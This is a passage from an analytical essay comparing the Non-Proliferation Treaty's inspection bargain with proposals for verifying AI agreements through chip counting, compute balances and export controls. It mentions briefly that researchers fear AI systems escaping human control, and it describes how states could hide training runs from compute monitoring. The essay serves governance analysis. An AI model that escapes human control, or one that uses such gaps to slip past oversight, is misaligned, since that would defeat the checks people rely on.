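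The later drafts added that safeguards should be consistent with Article IV and with Article III's protection of economic development. In these drafts, Article IV serves as a limit on inspection, as it had for West Germany and Japan in 1967, rather than as a benefit offered in return for accepting inspection.

The final draft also urged states not to attack peaceful nuclear plants, without mentioning Iran. It did not explain how the IAEA should inspect plants in a war zone, which the blog post calls a regrettable omission.

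Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty's obligations still apply (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), thinks this kind of reassurance misses the point, because a treaty also depends on its members' continued political support. The evidence on inspection is mixed so far. Two more states brought protocols into force in 2026, but the state whose nuclear material most worries the IAEA kept inspectors away from nearly all of it.

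## Do states that develop AI face a comparable bargain?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has become a common model for proposals to control artificial intelligence. Creating the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of computation, which runs on expensive, specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Some researchers fear that future systems could help people make weapons or could escape human control, and they propose that international inspectors count the chips and check how data centres use them. No treaty yet requires any country to admit such inspectors.

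Whether the bargain of 1968 is a useful guide depends on which countries are making the deal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats the United States and China as the only two jurisdictions where companies develop frontier models. These two could agree to restrain each other, or a leading country could supply chips or models to buyers that accept inspection. "An NPT for AI" can mean either deal, but states would have different reasons for accepting each.

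| Term of the deal | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Agreement between the United States and China | Chips or models supplied to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inspected | States without nuclear weapons, most of them buyers of nuclear technology | Both leaders | The buyers |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips, and the operations they perform | Imported chips, and who uses them |
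| What the inspected state gets | A promise of peaceful technology, reassurance about rivals and limits on inspection | The other side's restraint | Continued access to chips or models |
| Who is exempt | The five nuclear-weapon states | Countries with few advanced chips, at least at first | The supplier |

Article III exempted the countries with the most dangerous plants. An AI agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model could not do the same, because American and Chinese companies are the most likely to build one. Inspectors would have to start with those companies. An agreement meant only to keep advanced chips away from certain countries could exempt the United States and China.

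### An agreement between the leaders

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, has written one of the most detailed proposals for such an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises this "Plan A" and examines a weakness in agreements of its kind. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They pause frontier development in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies may train models only in audited clusters of chips.

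The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its parties would move nearly all their AI chips, and every cluster above a small size, into declared buildings, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used or confirm that they were switched off. The institute thought this was the only feasible method short of destroying the world's AI chips, because today's chips lack the security features needed for remote monitoring.

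Under both plans, each country would accept inspectors mainly to find out whether the other was keeping its promise, much as Tage Erlander's Sweden wanted a treaty because it would bind West Germany. Neither plan depends on a gift of technology, and neither leader could complain of inferior status, since both would be inspected. A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

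*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a pause in AI development weakens as computing power grows. If companies keep installing chips during the pause, a country that cheats after a few years has far more of them than at the start and can secretly reach the frozen frontier sooner. In one of the paper's cases, a follower six months behind the leader, with equal computing power, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An annual ceiling on inspection, like the one in the 1971 model agreement, would soon be too low unless it rose with the number of chips.

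Punishment is another difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states that make AI chips equip many of them with features that can show whether the owner is following agreed rules. These features would not stop a violation, so the other parties would have to retaliate, probably by ending their own compliance. In Verdier's terms, the punishment for cheating would largely be the loss of the deal. That might deter a country that wanted the deal to last, but not one that expected a secret lead to be decisive.

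Leaders also have to want the agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both saw an interest in limiting the spread of such weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

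*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes modest first steps, including an exchange of information about the locations of major data centres and the abilities of unreleased models. This would resemble the initial report that a non-nuclear state sends the IAEA, except that nobody would check the information at first. The paper also warns that governments may get no reliable signal before it is too late to restrain AI development. If that is right, they can't count on an event like India's 1974 nuclear test to change their minds in time.

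### Chips in return for inspection

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University has proposed a deal that is closer to Article III, a "Secure Chips Agreement", in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), written in 2024. The agreement's members would export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to comply with its safeguards. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and help share the technology's benefits.

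This would make the exchange far more explicit than it was in 1968. For years, a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could buy a reactor while accepting less inspection than a member, but a country outside Belfield's agreement would lose access to the chips. Suppliers would also have more power over buyers. According to Belfield, each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. New chips replace old ones so quickly that a buyer who wants to stay competitive cannot rely on a stockpile. Argentina could turn to West Germany when Canada raised its conditions, but a country that wanted the best AI chips would find fewer alternatives.

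Other proposals use the same incentive. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, allows members to sell chips only to other members. The draft calls the ability to make and own chips without a hostile response a "positive incentive" to join. Non-members could still rent computing power from members, under monitoring.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies conditional access to models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. An operator would face closer inspection if its pattern of computing did not match what it had declared, if it missed a report, or if it carried out a training run above an agreed size. A credible outside complaint could also lead to closer inspection. Operators that broke the rules would have to correct the problem under closer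 monitoring, and those that persisted could lose access to the computing power that the scheme governed.

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, in which participating countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The same year Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested an "NPT+" that would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, under rules on its use, and give other countries a share of the benefits. Hatz notes that such schemes partly respond to the difficulty of verification, since they might need less intrusive monitoring.

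The strongest objection is that China might be left out. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China more likely than one that included it, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American chip controls and Western fear of Chinese spies. Such an agency might assure its members that Japan and Germany were following the rules, but it could tell them little about China, one of the two countries where a dangerous model was most likely to appear. France's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did less damage because France already had the bomb, and the treaty's purpose was to stop others from getting it.

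Belfield also concedes that the agreement would divide countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. The agreement would also encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and ways to train models with less computing power. A government that hopes to build its own chip industry could object to a "technological freeze", as Brazil did with the 1968 treaty.

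An agreement that preserves one country's lead will also look unfair to its rival. Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to keep the American advantage. Belfield answers that his scheme would be kinder to China than the export controls of the time, which gave it no way to regain access to the best chips. This is a reasonable defence of the scheme as policy, but Beijing would still have to accept inspection by an agency of its rival's allies.

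The exchange would work best on countries that need chips for large data centres and cannot make their own. These countries could accept inspection in return for technology, as the popular account of the 1968 treaty suggests non-nuclear states did. Most countries have no such data centres and would give up little by accepting inspectors, as Mexico and Nigeria gave up little in 1968.

### Security conditions on American chip exports

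The United States has tried several ways of attaching conditions to chip exports without a treaty. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. According to Tom's Hardware, the United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, and countries in the bottom group could buy nothing. In the middle group, a country's unapproved buyers could together import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements could obtain up to 320,000. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* noted that the approval scheme for data centres would give the American government more visibility into them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

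In early 2026 American officials considered chip export rules that looked more like inspection. Under a draft seen by the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to Washington, as Saudi Arabia had already had to do. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by American export control officials. Saif Khan, who worked on national security under Biden, thought the draft could help prevent chips from being diverted to China but called its licence requirements "overly broad".

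Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai objected that the review would be "one-way transparency", because buyers would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, including what a data centre was for. West German and Japanese companies had made much the same complaint about the IAEA. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule on 13 March 2026 without giving details.

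The current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a client note by the American law firm Holland & Knight, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The exporter must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide it, American officials presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

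The obligation continues after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that later begins to sell Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing needs American permission, even for chips it already has. American inspectors in the 1950s similarly tracked reactor fuel into whatever the customer made with it.

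Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because American officials think these countries pose a higher risk of diversion. About 40 other countries were already subject to licensing, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement in the five countries but must report every month, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

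These arrangements resemble the bilateral agreements of 1955 more than Article III. The supplier writes the conditions, they apply only to customers, and no international body checks the supplier. The arrangements are also narrower in one respect than the old agreements, under which American inspectors visited reactors and counted fuel elements. The new rule requires exporters and data centres to do most of the checking, which covers customers' identity and ownership. An operator could satisfy every condition while one of its permitted customers trained a dangerous model.

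### A compute balance

If inspectors did enter data centres, they could keep accounts that look much like material accountancy. Take an illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the owner uses 40 per cent of this capacity:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the jobs the owner has declared account for only 90 per cent of that, 3.1 × 10^25 operations are unaccounted for. This is about three times the 10^25 training operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", unless its developer can show otherwise. It is also more than the 2 × 10^25 that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

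Inspectors would therefore need accurate figures to catch a hidden run of 10^25 operations. With the same odds of detection and false alarm as in the earlier plutonium example, the uncertainty in the balance (one standard deviation) could be no more than about 1 per cent. Counting chips alone would not be accurate enough, because it gives only the cluster's maximum, about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. An owner who reported using 40 per cent of that capacity when the true figure was 41.3 per cent would have hidden enough computation to cross the European threshold.

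Some of the necessary information may soon exist. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Imports show how much capacity a data centre could have, and power use gives a rough estimate of how busy the chips are, though one far from accurate to within 1 per cent.

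The threshold in the new American rule is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 H100 chips, less than a hundredth of the cluster above. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 per cent use, they would take slightly more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule can therefore apply to customers with far less capacity than they would need to train a very large model quickly, though it was designed to count capacity for sale, not operations performed.

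A compute balance also lacks the physical stocktaking that completes a plutonium balance. Computation leaves nothing to weigh, and a chip looks the same after a secret training run as after a month of answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records made during the computation and a way to know that nobody had altered them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one test, in which inspectors rerun a declared job and check whether the result matches. This resembles the IAEA's practice of taking duplicate samples from Euratom, and it works only if the inspectors choose which jobs to repeat.

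Even a perfect balance would measure only the quantity of computation. The same 3.1 × 10^26 operations could train a language model, recommend films or simulate the climate. A small amount of extra training can give an existing model new abilities, and copying a finished model takes no training. Belfield explains that regulators use thresholds because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium would be alarming whoever had taken it, because a bomb-maker needs the material itself, whereas 10^25 missing operations might have been used for something harmless, such as a weather forecast.

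Progress in research weakens the measure further. If a better method lets a company train the same model with a tenth of the operations, a model that used to exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations can fall below it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how to keep advanced algorithms and valuable training data from spreading, as well as how to control chips. Algorithms and data are hard to count, as is the help with weapons that Article I forbids.

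The argument for starting with chips is that the alternatives are worse. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification Hatz reviews, thinks the problems could be manageable if governments focused on hardware and developed the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on hardware but warn that the comparison with uranium is limited because chips emit no radiation and so are harder to detect.

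### Inspectors who could copy the product

In 1967 some West Germans feared that an inspector would memorise the design of a centrifuge. Anyone who stole the design would still have had to build the machines, feed them uranium and run them for months to obtain anything useful. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and its owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

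Chinese and American negotiators would each have good reason to keep the other's inspectors away from such files, and a leak would harm more than the company. If inspection helped a third country or a criminal group obtain a dangerous model, it would cause the proliferation it was supposed to prevent. The IAEA never had quite this difficulty, since its inspectors could not carry off a bomb's worth of plutonium unnoticed. Hatz's review describes the risk from released weights as having no direct nuclear parallel.

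Inspectors can, however, learn some things without access to the weights. They can count chips, check that they are switched off or measure a building's electricity use. Belfield suggests examining randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with their monitoring equipment. Another method sends a chip a mathematical problem and times the reply. If the reply is late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared job, but the inspector cannot tell what it is computing.

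These methods expose few secrets because inspectors learn little from them. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires access to the model, and repeating part of a training run may also require its data and weights. Inspectors at a fuel factory could tell whether anyone had diverted material by measuring what went in and came out, but inspectors of AI often need to know what a training run has produced.

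Commercial resistance could also stop an agreement before inspections began. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry, fearing for its trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

### Euratom's methods applied to AI

West Germany, Japan and their neighbours made inspection acceptable partly by using national or regional inspectors, securing the right to refuse individual inspectors and, much later, adopting managed access. Each of these measures could help with AI, though probably less than it helped with nuclear plants.

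The United States and China could adapt Euratom's auditor arrangement. American officials would inspect American data centres, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, and each side would verify a sample of the other's results. This would keep foreigners away from most secrets. But Euratom's inspectors did not work for the government whose industry they inspected. An American agency that inspected American companies would be closer to Japan's national system, which the IAEA accepted only alongside its own independent measurements. China would need at least that much independent measurement, because the American government and the companies might both want to hide a successful model.

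A regional layer is more plausible in the European Union, which already has some of the necessary powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers reach American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so the customers inspect the leaders' products, which reverses the usual direction of inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Providers accept this in order to sell to Europeans. That commercial exchange places no obligations on the providers' governments, and it gives the Commission no general right to count chips in the United States or China.

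An AI agreement could easily copy the right to refuse inspectors, but that might leave few people to send. Expertise in frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, so the United States and China might each reject a large share of the qualified candidates. Training neutral inspectors would take time.

Managed access would help protect screens, customer data and the layout of a data centre. But a covered server leaves no trace like the uranium dust that inspectors can sample in a nuclear plant. Inspectors would have to rely on reporting features in the chips that both sides trusted, and according to the draft treaty of 2025, existing chips were not secure enough for this. Until such features exist, the alternative is to gather the chips in a few declared buildings, which is a much greater burden on their owners than managed access is on a centrifuge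 manufacturer.

Belfield expected that building such institutions for AI might take "years or decades". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while the pace of AI puts governments under pressure to move faster.

### Where matters stood at the end of November 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but not about inspection. In September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay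 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Six days later the United States released its new chip rule, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

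The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way of checking this. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

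American AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and some have promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These promises resemble the voluntary offers of 1967 in that the companies chose to accept scrutiny. But Johnson's offer was addressed to foreign governments and led to an agreement with the IAEA, while the White House accord gives China no right to inspect the companies.

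The case that no comparable bargain exists is strong. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the 1968 treaty together because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, especially West Germany. In AI, the United States and China are mainly worried about each other, and the United States is restricting China's supply of chips. No group of countries has agreed to give up frontier AI, and no such group has been offered a promise like the one in Article IV. Buyers will accept some oversight as a condition of obtaining technology, but a buyer's compliance with a supplier's licence is not a bargain between states.

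The dialogue may still matter. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, without either side having to admit inspectors. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods could also come before a broader agreement, or they could be all that the two governments are willing to do.

Countries that buy American chips have less influence over the terms than West Germany or Japan had over Article III. Those two governments could delay ratification until the rules suited them. American officials put the November rule into effect three days after releasing it and allowed 60 days for comments. Data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
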